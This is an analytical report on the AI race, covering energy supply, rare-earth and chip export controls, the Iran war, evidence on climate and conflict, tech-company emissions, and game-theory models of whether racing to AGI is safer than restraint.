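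China has enough power for AI. If its new solar farms average 13% of their capacity and its new wind farms 22%, both cautious assumptions, they will together produce about 67 gigawatts on average. That is more than five times the yearly growth in demand from all the world's data centres.

China has plenty of electricity but too few chips to use it, and America has the opposite problem. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes energy as the main constraint on AI data centres outside China, while American chip restrictions hold China's total computing power well below America's. Plentiful electricity helps China make up for less efficient chips by running more of them, so this advantage will grow if Chinese factories can make enough chips.

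American companies present the comparison with China as a national emergency. OpenAI says the "electron gap" puts American leadership at risk. In a letter to the White House (OpenAI, 2025), the company asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year, about twice what the country added in 2024. It also asked for a strategic reserve of raw materials for AI infrastructure, according to Latitude Media. Anthropic cites China's 400 gigawatts when it asks for faster permits and for federal land for data centres.

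The phrase recalls the supposed missile gap of the late 1950s, but this gap is real. Still, OpenAI asked for much more than AI needs. Its target of 100 gigawatts a year for one country is about eight times the constant demand that all the world's data centres are expected to add annually. This is partly because power plants don't always run at full capacity, and OpenAI says the target also covers ordinary demand and the replacement of old plants. But OpenAI expects to buy a lot of electricity, so it benefits from public support for power plants whether or not China is ahead.

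### Emergency powers for AI

Government officials have made the same argument. Doug Burgum told senators in January 2025, before he became interior secretary, that the United States would lose the AI arms race to China without more reliable power. The Trump administration then took several legal steps.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump declares a national energy emergency and tells agencies to use emergency powers to approve energy projects faster |
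| 8 April 2025 | Trump cites AI data centres as a cause of surging demand and tells the Energy Department to keep power plants from closing where the grid needs them |
| 23 July 2025 | Trump orders faster federal permits for AI data centres that need more than 100 megawatts |
| 23 October 2025 | The energy secretary, Chris Wright, asks federal regulators for national rules on connecting very large customers to the grid |

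The January declaration linked America's technological lead to a reliable supply of energy. Three days later Trump told the World Economic Forum in Davos that he would use the emergency to approve power plants for AI. To speed up construction, President Biden had also ordered agencies in his last week in office to offer federal land for AI data centres that brought their own clean power.

Rivalry with China can't fully explain these policies. Trump's emergency order left wind and solar power out of its definition of energy, although developers expected solar to make up more than half of the generating capacity they added that year. A government concerned only with getting power to AI quickly would have included both.

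The orders can shorten federal reviews, but they can't produce electrical transformers or make a state give up its land. In New Mexico, federal regulators still began the longer pipeline review more than a year after Trump declared the emergency. The steps loosen rules on construction and pollution, but not on AI testing, so they make faster AI development physically possible without directly changing how carefully a company checks its models.

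### Rare earths against chips

Rare earths are 17 metals with unusual magnetic and optical properties. China refines about 90% of the world's supply and makes a similar share of the strongest magnets. Chipmaking uses only small quantities of rare earths, but they are hard to replace. Rare-earth magnets drive the motors that position silicon wafers inside chipmaking machines, and coatings made with yttrium, one of the 17, protect the chambers in which hot, charged gas etches the circuits.

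Over less than a year, the United States and China repeatedly used their control of one input to gain concessions on another.

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Tightens its chip controls | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the next day |
| April 2025 | Sharply raises tariffs | Requires export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them |
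| May to July 2025 | Restricts sales of chip-design software, then lifts the restriction | Agrees to approve rare-earth exports faster |
| September and October 2025 | Extends its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones | Announces controls on five more rare earths and on foreign products that contain Chinese ones |
| 30 October 2025 | Agrees to suspend the ownership rule for a year | Agrees to suspend the October controls for a year |

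China's October rules were the most ambitious. A company outside China would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. For a chipmaking machine worth $200 million, $200,000 of the metals would have been enough. Chinese officials would have decided case by case on exports for making the most advanced chips and for AI research with possible military uses. The rules largely copied the method that the United States had used against China to control foreign-made chips.

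The April controls were a response to tariffs. The December ban and the October rules came within days of American technology restrictions, although the October rules were so detailed that they must have taken longer to prepare.

China used its control over magnet supplies to loosen US limits on chip sales at least once. In July 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that letting Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China again was part of the agreement on magnets. China's AI developers stood to gain compute as a result.

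The October truce left the April licences in place and ran until 10 November 2026. In the same month Washington restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad. Rhodium Group had listed this among the measures that Beijing "stands ready to retaliate" against, using its control of critical inputs. Each government can reimpose its restrictions whether or not they keep extending the truce.

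So far, the mineral controls seem to have had little effect on the amount of frontier compute. Rhodium Group thinks the controls threaten robots, drones and self-driving cars more, because these need many magnets and batteries. Data centres are exposed mainly through their electrical equipment. AI servers' power draw can change by more than half of their rated capacity within a second, and operators increasingly use batteries to smooth these swings. The IEA reports that trade restrictions have already targeted batteries and the minerals in advanced power electronics.

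The controls have had a clearer effect on what governments want. In July 2025, the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs America's only large rare-earth mine. Beijing has similarly paid to build its own chip industry. Both governments could have reason to spend this way even if they weren't racing to build AGI.

These limits have a mixed effect on agreement between rivals. Each side's ability to hurt the other helped produce a truce within three weeks of China's October announcement, but the truce covered trade and did not limit AI. It also gave both countries a reason to end their dependence on each other, and a country that no longer needs its rival's minerals or chips has less to lose by breaking the next deal.

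### The war on Iran

The American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, disrupted shipments of liquefied natural gas through the Strait of Hormuz. Gas prices in Asia and Europe rose to their highest since the energy crisis of 2022–23, according to the IEA. The United States produces its own gas, so its data centres were less exposed than the chip factories of Taiwan and South Korea, which depend on imported fuel. The IEA still expected global electricity demand to grow by 3.6% in 2026, up from 3% in 2025.

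The war also threatened the supply of helium, which chip factories use to cool wafers and detect leaks and which is difficult to store for long. Before the war, Qatar produced about a third of the world's helium as a by-product of its natural gas and shipped it through the same strait. Any loss of helium didn't stop AI chip sales from growing. Nvidia reported that August that its data-centre revenue had more than doubled, and it warned of a shortage of memory rather than helium.

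The consequences may be greater for the Gulf's plans to host AI. The region has cheap energy, land and ample government money, so building there could shorten American companies' wait for power. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, as large as the training site Anthropic expects to need in 2028. During the war, Iran attacked data centres with drones. The IEA says the conflict could affect where companies build and which fuels they use, but that its wider effects are still unknown.

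Clancy and Naugle compare a country's AI capacity with its air power. An air force that relies on another country's airfields can lose access to them, and the airfields are fixed targets. American chips in the Gulf have both weaknesses. Attacks on data centres like Iran's make it harder for a country to speed up, because some of the sites with the best power supply become risky. They could also make rivals more suspicious of each other, because governments have now seen an enemy carry out such an attack. But Iran was already at war with the United States, so its attacks don't show that a state would start a war to hold back a rival's AI.

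### Does scarcity make developers less careful?

There are three main arguments that limits on electricity and raw materials intensify the race. A developer short of power has less compute to divide between safety research and everything else. A developer whose expensive chips have sat idle waiting for a power connection may want to make up the lost time by testing its next model less. And a power shortage that holds back American companies but not Chinese ones could narrow the gap between them. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a narrower gap makes the leader take more risks.

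These arguments are plausible, but the research behind them is mostly theoretical. Jensen and colleagues' equations apply to shortages of power as well as chips, because both reduce the compute a developer can use. The answer therefore again depends on how much harder safety becomes as AI improves. Clancy and Naugle measure national AI power by computing capacity and the number of frontier models, but they don't measure how safe those models are. The IEA has the best data on the shortages themselves, but it studies their effects on energy, not on AI testing.

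Companies' known behaviour gives the arguments little support. People who described OpenAI's decision to cut its testing time blamed competitors, not a lack of electricity. A better test would compare how long a company spent checking its models before and after a major data centre opened late. Oracle's campus in New Mexico may eventually provide such a case, though OpenAI has so many other sources of compute that one delay might make no visible difference.

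A shortage that slowed every lab equally could also make AI safer, as the common rule does in Gan's model. Unlike that rule, a shortage is temporary and leaves every lab trying to go faster. The IEA thinks investment in turbines, grids and chip factories could make demand after 2030 grow even more than the agency now projects. If so, the present shortage will have delayed part of the build-out by a few years but encouraged investment that makes a larger one possible.

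## Does climate change push countries and companies toward riskier AI?

Climate change has probably had little effect so far on how dangerous AI development is. Heat and drought raise the risk of violence in poor countries with weak governments, but no study appears to have examined whether climate pressure makes governments or companies less careful with AI. AI's effect on the climate is easier to document. The AI boom has strained electricity supplies, increased technology companies' emissions and helped keep old coal plants open. Some people see climate change as a reason to build powerful AI sooner, which could become an argument for accepting more risk.

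### From drought to autonomous weapons

One version of the argument that climate change makes AI more dangerous comes from *Should longtermists focus more on climate resilience*, a post and discussion on a forum of the effective altruism movement. A critic in the discussion broke one of the post's arguments into three links:

1. Climate change causes extremism and instability around the world.
2. Instability leads to more development of lethal autonomous weapons, which attack without a person choosing each target.
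3. These weapons make an AI catastrophe more likely, for example because a system built to kill an enemy population misinterprets its mission and goes further.

The post's author added that tension between politically extreme governments could make it much harder to agree on international rules for AGI.

The critic doubted all three links. The United States has used Predator drones since 1995 because they are effective, even as the level of extremism changed several times. Most terrorist groups probably can't develop advanced autonomous weapons. And companies have strong economic reasons to build AI that pursues goals, whether or not armies want it. Even if each link had a 70% chance of being right, the critic wrote, the whole chain would have only a 34% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

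That 34% is the chance that all three links work in the direction the argument requires, not the chance of an AI catastrophe. The chance that climate change makes AI more dangerous could be higher, because two links that both work in reverse would cancel out. If every link must push one way or the other, counting those cases raises the chance of a harmful overall effect to 53%. If a failed link has no effect, the figure stays at 34%. Both calculations assume that the links are independent and use an illustrative 70% chance for each link.

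The calculation also leaves out the size of the effect, which matters more. Suppose, with invented numbers, it were certain that climate change raises conflict by 10%, that this raises spending on military AI by 2%, and that the extra spending raises the risk of an AI catastrophe by 1%. A risk of 20% would then become 20.2%. Every link in the chain can be real and the overall effect on risk still small.

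The author replied that climate stress strains many connected parts of society at once, so refuting one causal chain doesn't refute the others. This is a reasonable point. If three independent chains each had a 34% chance of being right, there would be a 72% chance that at least one was. But most such chains begin with the same claim, that climate change causes instability. If all three shared that link, the chance would fall to 61%, and if the claim were false, all three would fail. Climate change may also reduce the danger from AI in some ways, since a government that has to rebuild flooded cities has less money for data centres.

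The discussion did persuade the author to lower the estimate of the effect. The author had guessed in the post that climate change would multiply existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, at least tenfold. Another commenter pointed out that the philosopher Toby Ord had estimated that a war between great powers would increase the risk by only about 10%. The author agreed that a tenfold increase made no sense for AI, because it would turn a 10% risk into a certainty, and changed the estimate to 10%. That figure comes from Ord's estimate for war, so it isn't independent evidence about climate.

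### How much heat and drought raise the risk of conflict

Researchers have studied the first link far more than the others. They can't experiment on the climate, so the most careful studies compare violence in a district's hot or dry years with violence in its normal years, after allowing for trends that affect every district. Comparing Nigeria with South Africa, for example, would be much less informative, because the two countries differ in so many other ways.

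*Climate and Conflict* (Burke, Hsiang and Miguel, 2015) combined the results of 55 studies. It found that each one-standard-deviation rise in temperature increased violence between individuals by 2.4% and conflict between groups, from riots to civil wars, by 11.3%. A year one standard deviation warmer than a place's average is hotter than about five years in six there. The percentages are relative increases, so an 11.3% rise would turn a 5% yearly chance of conflict into about 5.6%.

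More recent research has found smaller effects. *New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict* (Burke, Ferguson and colleagues, 2025) reports a median increase in group conflict of 5% per standard deviation across 47 studies, roughly half the earlier estimate. The International Growth Centre's summary, *Does climate change cause conflict*, puts the increase at only about 2.5% for a "moderate worsening" of the climate, which can mean less rain as well as more heat. *Climate change and conflict* (Burke, Hsiang and Miguel) projects that warming up to 2050 will raise group conflict by 4.9 to 9.8% if societies don't adapt in new ways.

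All these studies mostly measure responses to short-term weather, which may differ from responses to decades of climate change. Over that time, people may adapt by irrigating fields or changing crops, or repeated bad harvests may wear them down. But a study that covers a century can't easily separate the effect of the climate from everything else that changed.

The effects also differ greatly between places, which the averages don't show. Rice University's *Climate patterns may shape where violent conflict risks are amplified* summarizes a 2026 study of more than 500 outbreaks of conflict since 1950. In it, the statistician Tyler Bagwell explains that El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific Ocean, raises the risk mainly where it brings drought. The researchers found no credible effect where it brings rain. But *The Impact of Climate Change on Conflict* (Koubi, 2025) cites research which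 found that cattle raids and attacks on civilians in the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara, were more common in wetter periods, when herds were healthier and more worth stealing.

Researchers disagreed so much about how climate affects armed conflict that Mach, Kraan and colleagues (2019) brought together 11 leading experts, including some who had published opposing conclusions, for *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict*. Each was interviewed for six to eight hours, and the group then met for two days. Their best estimates were that climate had influenced between 3 and 20% of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the past century. They ranked it low among 16 causes, well behind poverty, weak government, inequality between groups and recent violence.

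On average, the experts thought climate had substantially increased the risk in 5% of conflicts so far. They put the chance of a substantial increase at 13% if the world warms by 2°C above preindustrial levels, and at 26% if it warms by 4°C. Individual answers for 4°C ranged from 10% to 50%. These figures are informed judgments rather than measurements, but even experts who had long argued with each other agreed that climate plays some part and that other causes matter much more.

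### What happened in Syria

Syria's civil war is the best-known example of a war often blamed on climate change. A severe drought from 2007 to 2010 ruined farms and drove many families into cities, and the uprising began in March 2011. *Attributing excess conflict risk in Syria to anthropogenic climate change* (Hsiang and Burke, 2025) estimates how much of the risk of war came from human-caused warming.

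Winter rainfall during the drought was 2.48 standard deviations below normal, and an earlier study had attributed 44% of the shortfall, or about 1.08 standard deviations, to human activity. Each standard deviation of lasting drought raises the risk of conflict by about 3.54% on average worldwide. Multiplying 1.08 by 3.54% gives an increase of 3.8%. After allowing for uncertainty in both numbers, Hsiang and Burke estimated an increase of about 3.6%, with a likely range of 1.1 to 7.3%. If Syria had a 20% chance of civil war without the drought, the human contribution to the drought would have added less than one percentage point.

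The estimate leaves out Syria's unusual heat in those years, which probably raised the risk further. It also assumes that Syria responded to drought like an average country. *Climate change as a driver of armed conflict* (2026), a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, finds little evidence that drought or migration did much to cause the Syrian protests. The protesters' demands were political, as in neighbouring countries, and the government's brutal response turned the protests into a war.

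### Civil wars and great powers

Hardly any of this evidence concerns the countries that build frontier AI. Mach and colleagues deliberately excluded wars between states. The Joint Research Centre concludes that climate matters more for local violence, such as fights between farmers and herders, than for major civil wars or wars between states. It mentions concern that climate change could cause more wars between states, perhaps over rivers or the Arctic, but has low confidence in this.

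Wealth also weakens the link. In a study of Africa since 1989, Burke and colleagues found that high temperatures had a far smaller effect on conflict in countries with higher incomes. The United States and China are richer than most of the countries in that study and have much stronger governments. A drought in either could do enormous damage without bringing them closer to war.

Even countries that share scarce water usually find a way to divide it. Ethiopia has dammed the Nile upstream of Egypt, which gets about 90% of its fresh water from the river. Koubi describes serious tension over the Nile, but notes that states have cooperated over shared rivers more often than the phrase "water wars" suggests. The Arctic involves great powers more directly, because melting ice is exposing resources that Russia and others want. Competition for them might well increase tension between Russia and the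 West, but it is much less likely to cause conflict between the United States and China, whose main disputes are over Taiwan, trade and technology.

A climate-related war in a poor country could still affect AI by drawing in great powers or worsening relations between them. But such wars don't necessarily prevent rivals from reaching agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaty limiting nuclear arms in 1972, while Soviet weapons were being used against American troops in Vietnam. Political rivalry has more clearly damaged cooperation on climate than climate change has worsened rivalry. In August 2022 China suspended climate talks with the United States because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan.

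Timing also limits the effect. If group conflict rises evenly by 5 to 10% over the 25 years to 2050, it will rise by about 2 to 4% over the next decade. Many people who worry about a race to AGI expect the race to be decided within that decade.

### Why scarcity alone does not explain war

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that shortages cause wars. The political scientist Chris Blattman argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that war is so destructive that rivals almost always have a deal they would both prefer. If two equally strong states dispute a river worth 100, and war would destroy 20 of that value, each can expect 40 from fighting, so both would prefer any division that gives each more than 40. If drought halves the river's value and war would still destroy a fifth of it, each can expect 20 from fighting, so both would still prefer any division that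 gives each more than 20.

Blattman attributes war to five things that prevent such deals: leaders who don't bear the losses from fighting, motives such as glory or revenge, uncertainty about the other side's strength, misperceptions, and "commitment problems", in which one side can't trust the other to keep a deal. He accepts that the evidence that climate causes conflict is somewhat better than the evidence that water shortages do, but finds it puzzling that a weather shock would lead to years of war.

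A participant in the forum discussion replied that a shortage could end a fragile peace that would otherwise have lasted. This is possible and fits the findings about poor and divided countries. Climate change could also cause one of Blattman's five problems. For example, if a dam will soon give an upstream state control over its neighbour's water, the neighbour may fight now because it doubts that the upstream state would keep a promise to share.

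AI could create the same problem on a much larger scale. A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI has good reason to doubt the rival's promises about what it will do afterwards. If Blattman is right, fear of a rival's AI is a more plausible cause of war between great powers than drought is.

### Is climate change a reason to build AI faster?

The best argument for building AI quickly starts from the world's poor record on cutting emissions. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100. AI that could do research might find cheaper batteries, better ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air, or a practical design for fusion power, and every year of delay adds emissions that will warm the planet for centuries. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said in 2024 that the world was going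 to miss its climate goals anyway and that he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than constrain AI.

Estimates of how much AI could cut emissions are large. The IEA calculated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that wide use of existing AI applications could cut carbon dioxide emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, or about 5% of emissions from energy. That is between four and five times the 300 million tonnes it expected data centres to cause that year. The economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues, in *Green and intelligent* (2025), put the possible reduction at 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035 from three areas alone: electricity, cars, and alternatives to meat and dairy.

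These savings depend mostly on people using AI, and much less on who builds the most capable model first. Software can already forecast the wind, find methane leaks and run buildings more efficiently. The IEA warned that these uses might not spread, and that some savings could disappear if, for example, self-driving cars led people to travel more. Oil companies also use AI to find and extract more oil. Wind and solar farms, which can be designed without superintelligent AI, are waiting years for a grid connection.

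A future AI might do far more than current software. Even if it could end all carbon dioxide emissions on the day it arrived, postponing it by a year for safety work would add about 0.02°C of warming. The world emits roughly 42 billion tonnes a year, and according to the UN's climate panel, every trillion tonnes warms the planet by about 0.45°C.

That harm is real but small compared with the risks that people hope to reduce by waiting. In Gan's model, the common rule cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6% but takes 51 months longer than racing. By the same best-case calculation, that delay would add about 0.08°C of warming. Someone who thinks Gan's risk figures are ten times too high could still find the delay worthwhile. The climate argument supports spending more on useful applications of AI, but it is a weak reason to skip safety tests.

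### Company emissions and climate targets

The largest technology companies made ambitious climate promises before the AI boom. Their reports in 2025 showed emissions moving in the wrong direction.

| Company | Change in emissions | Original target |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Up 51% between 2019 and 2024 | Net zero by 2030 |
| Microsoft | Up 23.4% between 2020 and 2024 | Remove more carbon than it emits by 2030 |
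| Amazon | Up 6% between 2023 and 2024 | Net zero by 2040 |

AI is only part of the reason. Amazon also runs a huge delivery business, and much of the increase at Microsoft came from suppliers, including those that make the steel, concrete and chips for new data centres. Buying clean power can help considerably. Google reported that its data centres used 27% more electricity in 2024, but emissions from their energy use fell by 12%. The 12% figure counts the clean power Google buys, even though that power doesn't always reach its data centres when they need it.

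Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in 2024 that AI's rapid growth had moved the company's climate goal much further away. Google began describing its 2030 target as a "moonshot". Canada's National Observer reported in September 2025 that Google had removed its net-zero pledge from its main sustainability page, though neither Google nor Microsoft announced that it had abandoned its goal.

Data centres still cause little warming. Kitson reported in November 2026 that the IEA expects data centres' carbon dioxide emissions to rise by 70% by 2030. At 300 million tonnes a year, a decade of emissions would warm the planet by little more than 0.001°C. AI's own emissions therefore can't do much to increase conflict, whatever the link between climate and war turns out to be.

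The missed targets may be better evidence about corporate promises than about the climate. Like AI companies' safety policies, the targets were voluntary, and the companies set them before knowing how much they would cost to meet. When competition raised that cost, the companies kept expanding. Safety promises might last longer, because a company has more to lose from its own AI disaster than from its small share of global warming. But the companies' record on climate targets is a good reason not to rely on a voluntary promise that becomes expensive to keep.

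### Coal plants that stayed open

Governments have loosened climate limits as well. In May 2025, eight days before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, the US Energy Department ordered it to keep running. The department renewed the order every few months and, in December, issued similar orders for coal plants in Washington state, Indiana and Colorado. Campbell's owner reported that compliance had cost $80 million by the end of September 2025, after subtracting its revenue from selling the electricity.

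The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, has cited the AI race as one reason the country needs more round-the-clock power. But the Trump administration wanted to save the coal industry in any case, and Michigan officials disputed that there was an emergency. Demand from data centres has had a more direct effect in Georgia, where regulators agreed in July 2025 to let the main electricity company run coal units past their planned closing dates. The company expected data centres to account for most of its growth.

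Rhodium Group estimated in January 2026 that American greenhouse gas emissions rose 2.4% in 2025 and that power plants generated 13% more electricity from coal. It cited data centres as one cause, along with expensive natural gas and a cold winter.

### Heat, water and chip factories

Extreme weather can also interrupt AI work directly. On 19 July 2022, when the temperature in England passed 40°C for the first time on record, cooling systems failed at Google and Oracle data centres in London, and some customers lost service. A month later, officials in China's Sichuan province, which gets about 80% of its electricity from dams, closed factories for more than a week because of drought and heat.

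Many data centres cool their equipment by evaporating water, which saves electricity but can cause conflict with neighbours. The UN Development Programme's *New frontiers of conflict* describes data centres competing with farmers and communities for water in drought-stricken parts of South America. In 2024, a Chilean court partly withdrew approval for a Google data centre in Santiago and told officials to consider the effects of climate change on the local water supply. Google decided to redesign the project to use air cooling. The dispute slowed construction at one site, but it gave Google no obvious reason to test its models less.

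Taiwan's 2021 drought is the best test of whether a climate shock could slow AI development worldwide, because the island makes most of the world's advanced chips. No typhoon made landfall in 2020, and by spring 2021 Taiwan was in its worst drought in 56 years. Chip factories need large amounts of very pure water to rinse silicon wafers between manufacturing steps. The government told large industrial users in the driest areas to cut water use by up to 15%, and the chipmaker TSMC brought in water by truck.

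Production continued, and TSMC's revenue grew by about 25% in dollar terms that year. The company already recycled most of its water and could afford more. The drought hurt farmers much more. The government stopped irrigation on about 74,000 hectares, a fifth of Taiwan's irrigated land, and compensated the farmers. A longer drought could still cut the supply of chips.

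## Is it safer to win the race than to slow down?

Trying to win the race to AGI is safer than holding back only if a rival would race anyway, the rival's victory would be worse than the added risk of an accident, and the winner would use its lead to be careful. The last condition has the least evidence behind it, because leads are short and hard to protect, and developers have rarely used one to work on safety. The answer also depends heavily on how bad a rival's victory would be, so two people who agree about the technical dangers can still disagree about racing.

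### The case for racing

Many supporters of racing accept that AI could cause a catastrophe. They want to hurry anyway, for three reasons:

1. A rival, usually China, will build AGI whatever the United States does.
2. The rival's victory would be worse than the accident risk that hurrying adds.
3. A country that is ahead can later spend part of its lead on safety.

Aschenbrenner (2024) expects superintelligence to bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and warns that China is still in the contest. Rendall and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner as writing that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead, for example by doing more safety work just as AI began to improve itself. The United States could then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength.

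Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a similar plan, the "entente" strategy, in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. According to a summary by Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis, a coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI and use it to achieve "robust military superiority". The coalition would also share AI's benefits with more and more countries in return for their support. Anthropic's leaders have since backed a coordinated slowdown, so the essay may not reflect the pace Amodei would favour today.

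*Against racing to AGI* presents further arguments for racing, then disputes them. One is that AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, so a delay would make people wait longer for these benefits. Another is that safety researchers learn more from powerful models than from weak ones, and may be able to use the powerful ones as assistants.

Rendall and colleagues warn that if the United States races to build frontier AI, it could lose the race, provoke a war, or lose control of the AI.

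### Would the rival race anyway?

A country's decision to race can change its rival's plans. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* that an American race could become self-fulfilling by persuading China to join it. The United States might then lose to a rival that would not otherwise have raced.

The two authors don't say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what. They think such certainty is unrealistic. But this case most worries supporters of racing, and someone who deeply distrusts Beijing may feel close to certain.

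Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also put the argument into numbers. In the version they attribute to supporters of racing, a country gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both sides hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if only its rival races. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does. They lower the value of a joint race to 1 because of the dangers, and the value of racing alone to 3 because they doubt it would bring a decisive advantage. Racing alone is now no better than joint restraint, so if both sides are holding back, neither has a reason to start racing. But this result depends on the two values being exactly equal. If racing alone were worth 3.1, both sides would have a reason to race again.

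### RAND's model of the choice

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the think tank RAND, work out more precisely when the temptation disappears. In their model, two identical countries each choose between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. They choose at the same time, and one of them will be first to develop AGI. Four quantities decide what they should do:

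- A is the value of being first.
- B is the value of being second, which is still positive because the second country can use the technology too.
- x is the chance that a cautious country beats an accelerating one. It is below 50%. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance.
- c is the cost of the extra danger, which both countries bear if either one accelerates.

The next table uses invented numbers: 100 for being first, 20 for being second, and a 25% chance that the cautious country wins.

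| Choices | Payoffs if the danger costs 10 | Payoffs if the danger costs 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one accelerates | 70 for the accelerating country, 30 for the cautious one | 40 for the accelerating country, 0 for the cautious one |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 20 each |

If the danger counts as a loss of 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. It gets 70 instead of 60 if its rival is cautious, and 50 instead of 30 if its rival accelerates. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries accelerate and get 50, although each would have got 60 if both had been cautious.

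If the danger means a loss of 40, a country does better by matching its rival, whether the rival is cautious (60 instead of 40) or accelerating (20 instead of 0). This is a coordination game, in which joint caution and joint racing are both stable and the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do.

The situation is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating against a cautious rival, before counting the danger. In the example it is 0.25 × 80, or 20. A bigger prize, or a strategy that gives a bigger advantage, makes the dilemma more likely, and greater danger makes it less likely.

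Under other assumptions, caution would be the best choice whatever the rival did. This would be the case if hurrying made a country less likely to be first, perhaps because accidents turned the public against AI, or if it were better to come second and copy the winner. Abraham and colleagues think hurrying is unlikely to backfire in this way, but consider an advantage for the second country plausible.

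### What the model assumes about danger

In RAND's model, a country whose rival is accelerating always does better by accelerating too, because the model assumes that a second racing country adds no danger. Suppose instead that one accelerating country does 10 units of harm to each side, and a second adds another 30. A country that joined its rival in the race would then gain 20 units but suffer 30 units of extra harm, so it should let its rival go ahead. It would still benefit from racing against a cautious rival. Each country would therefore want to race while the other held back, as in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

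The model also assumes that both governments rate the danger equally. If one rates it at 10 and the other at 40, the optimistic government will accelerate whatever the other does. The pessimistic one will then accelerate too, because staying behind would be worse, so one overconfident government is enough to start the race.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls the race to superintelligence a "trust dilemma", which has the same structure as RAND's coordination game. Its main argument is that a government that thinks superintelligence could overpower every army should also see how terrible it would be to lose control of it, and should therefore prefer joint restraint to racing alone. The argument is sound for a government that takes both possibilities seriously, but leaders may believe that superintelligence would be that powerful and also that their own engineers can control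 it.

In a second version of the model, the countries invest every year until AGI arrives and earn something from AI in the meantime. In the example where the danger costs 10, accelerating alone is worth 10 more than joint caution when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, joint caution is stable only if it brings each country at least 1.1 more per year than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, it has to bring at least 10 more. Joint caution therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. But faster development may also earn more in the meantime, since companies win customers with better models, and then joint caution would not be stable at either probability.

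### How much extra risk is a lead worth?

RAND's cost of danger combines how likely a catastrophe is with how bad it would be. A break-even calculation separates the two. Suppose a country values its own victory at 1, a catastrophe at 0, and a rival's victory at 0.5 because it thinks that would be half as bad as a catastrophe. If the country is cautious, it has a 50% chance of being first, and there is a 10% chance of catastrophe.

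1. With caution, a future without catastrophe is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 on average. The chance of such a future is 90%, so caution is worth 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675.
2. Racing raises the country's chance of being first to 75%. A future without catastrophe is now worth 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875.
3. Racing breaks even if the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.675 ÷ 0.875, or 77.1%.

The country should therefore accept a risk of catastrophe of up to 22.9%, which is 12.9 percentage points more than before. The next table repeats the calculation for other cases.

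| How bad a rival's victory is compared with a catastrophe | Extra risk worth taking if racing raises the chance of being first from 50% to 55% | Extra risk worth taking if it raises the chance from 50% to 75% |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth as bad | 0.5 points | 2.3 points |
| Half as bad | 2.9 points | 12.9 points |
| Just as bad | 8.2 points | 30 points |

The acceptable extra risk varies by a factor of more than 60. When the rival's victory would be only fairly bad, the acceptable extra risk is roughly the rise in the chance of being first multiplied by the badness of that victory. For a rise of 25 percentage points and a badness of one tenth, this gives 2.5 points, close to the exact figure of 2.3.

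People have disagreed sharply about whether defeat or catastrophe is worse. According to Katzke and Futerman, Arthur Compton of the atomic bomb project said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. The Cold War slogan "better dead than Red" expressed the opposite priority. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. The lower rows of the table show that this could be rational for officials who thought that defeat was about half as bad as a catastrophe and that racing would greatly improve their chances.

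Katzke and Futerman give an example with different numbers, in which the United States thinks that building superintelligence has a 10% chance of ending in a loss of control. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one. Their example treats Chinese dominance as no better than a loss of control, so the United States should go ahead. But if a Chinese system would have the same 10% chance of escaping control, building is worthwhile only if Chinese dominance is at least about 44% as bad as losing control.

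These calculations make racing look better than it is because they leave out the rival's reaction. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the rival responds by racing too, and that doing so would bring the country's chance of being first back to 50%. In the worked example, the acceptable extra risk would then drop from 12.9 points to 6.9. A second racing country would probably also raise the risk of catastrophe.

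### Would a rival's victory be so much worse?

Whether an American victory would be better than a Chinese one depends on what the American victory would be like. Katzke and Futerman point out that the people who controlled an American superintelligence would gain overwhelming power over their own country too. Control might fall to one company, one project leader or part of the security services, and a coup would become much easier. Racing makes the risk worse, because a fast and secret project leaves the public little chance to decide who should control the system and under what rules.

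An American victory might be less bad than a Chinese one, because the United States has courts, elections and a free press that could restrain the winners, at least at first. But supporters of racing can't simply compare Chinese rule with American democracy as it is today, because the winning technology could change American democracy too.

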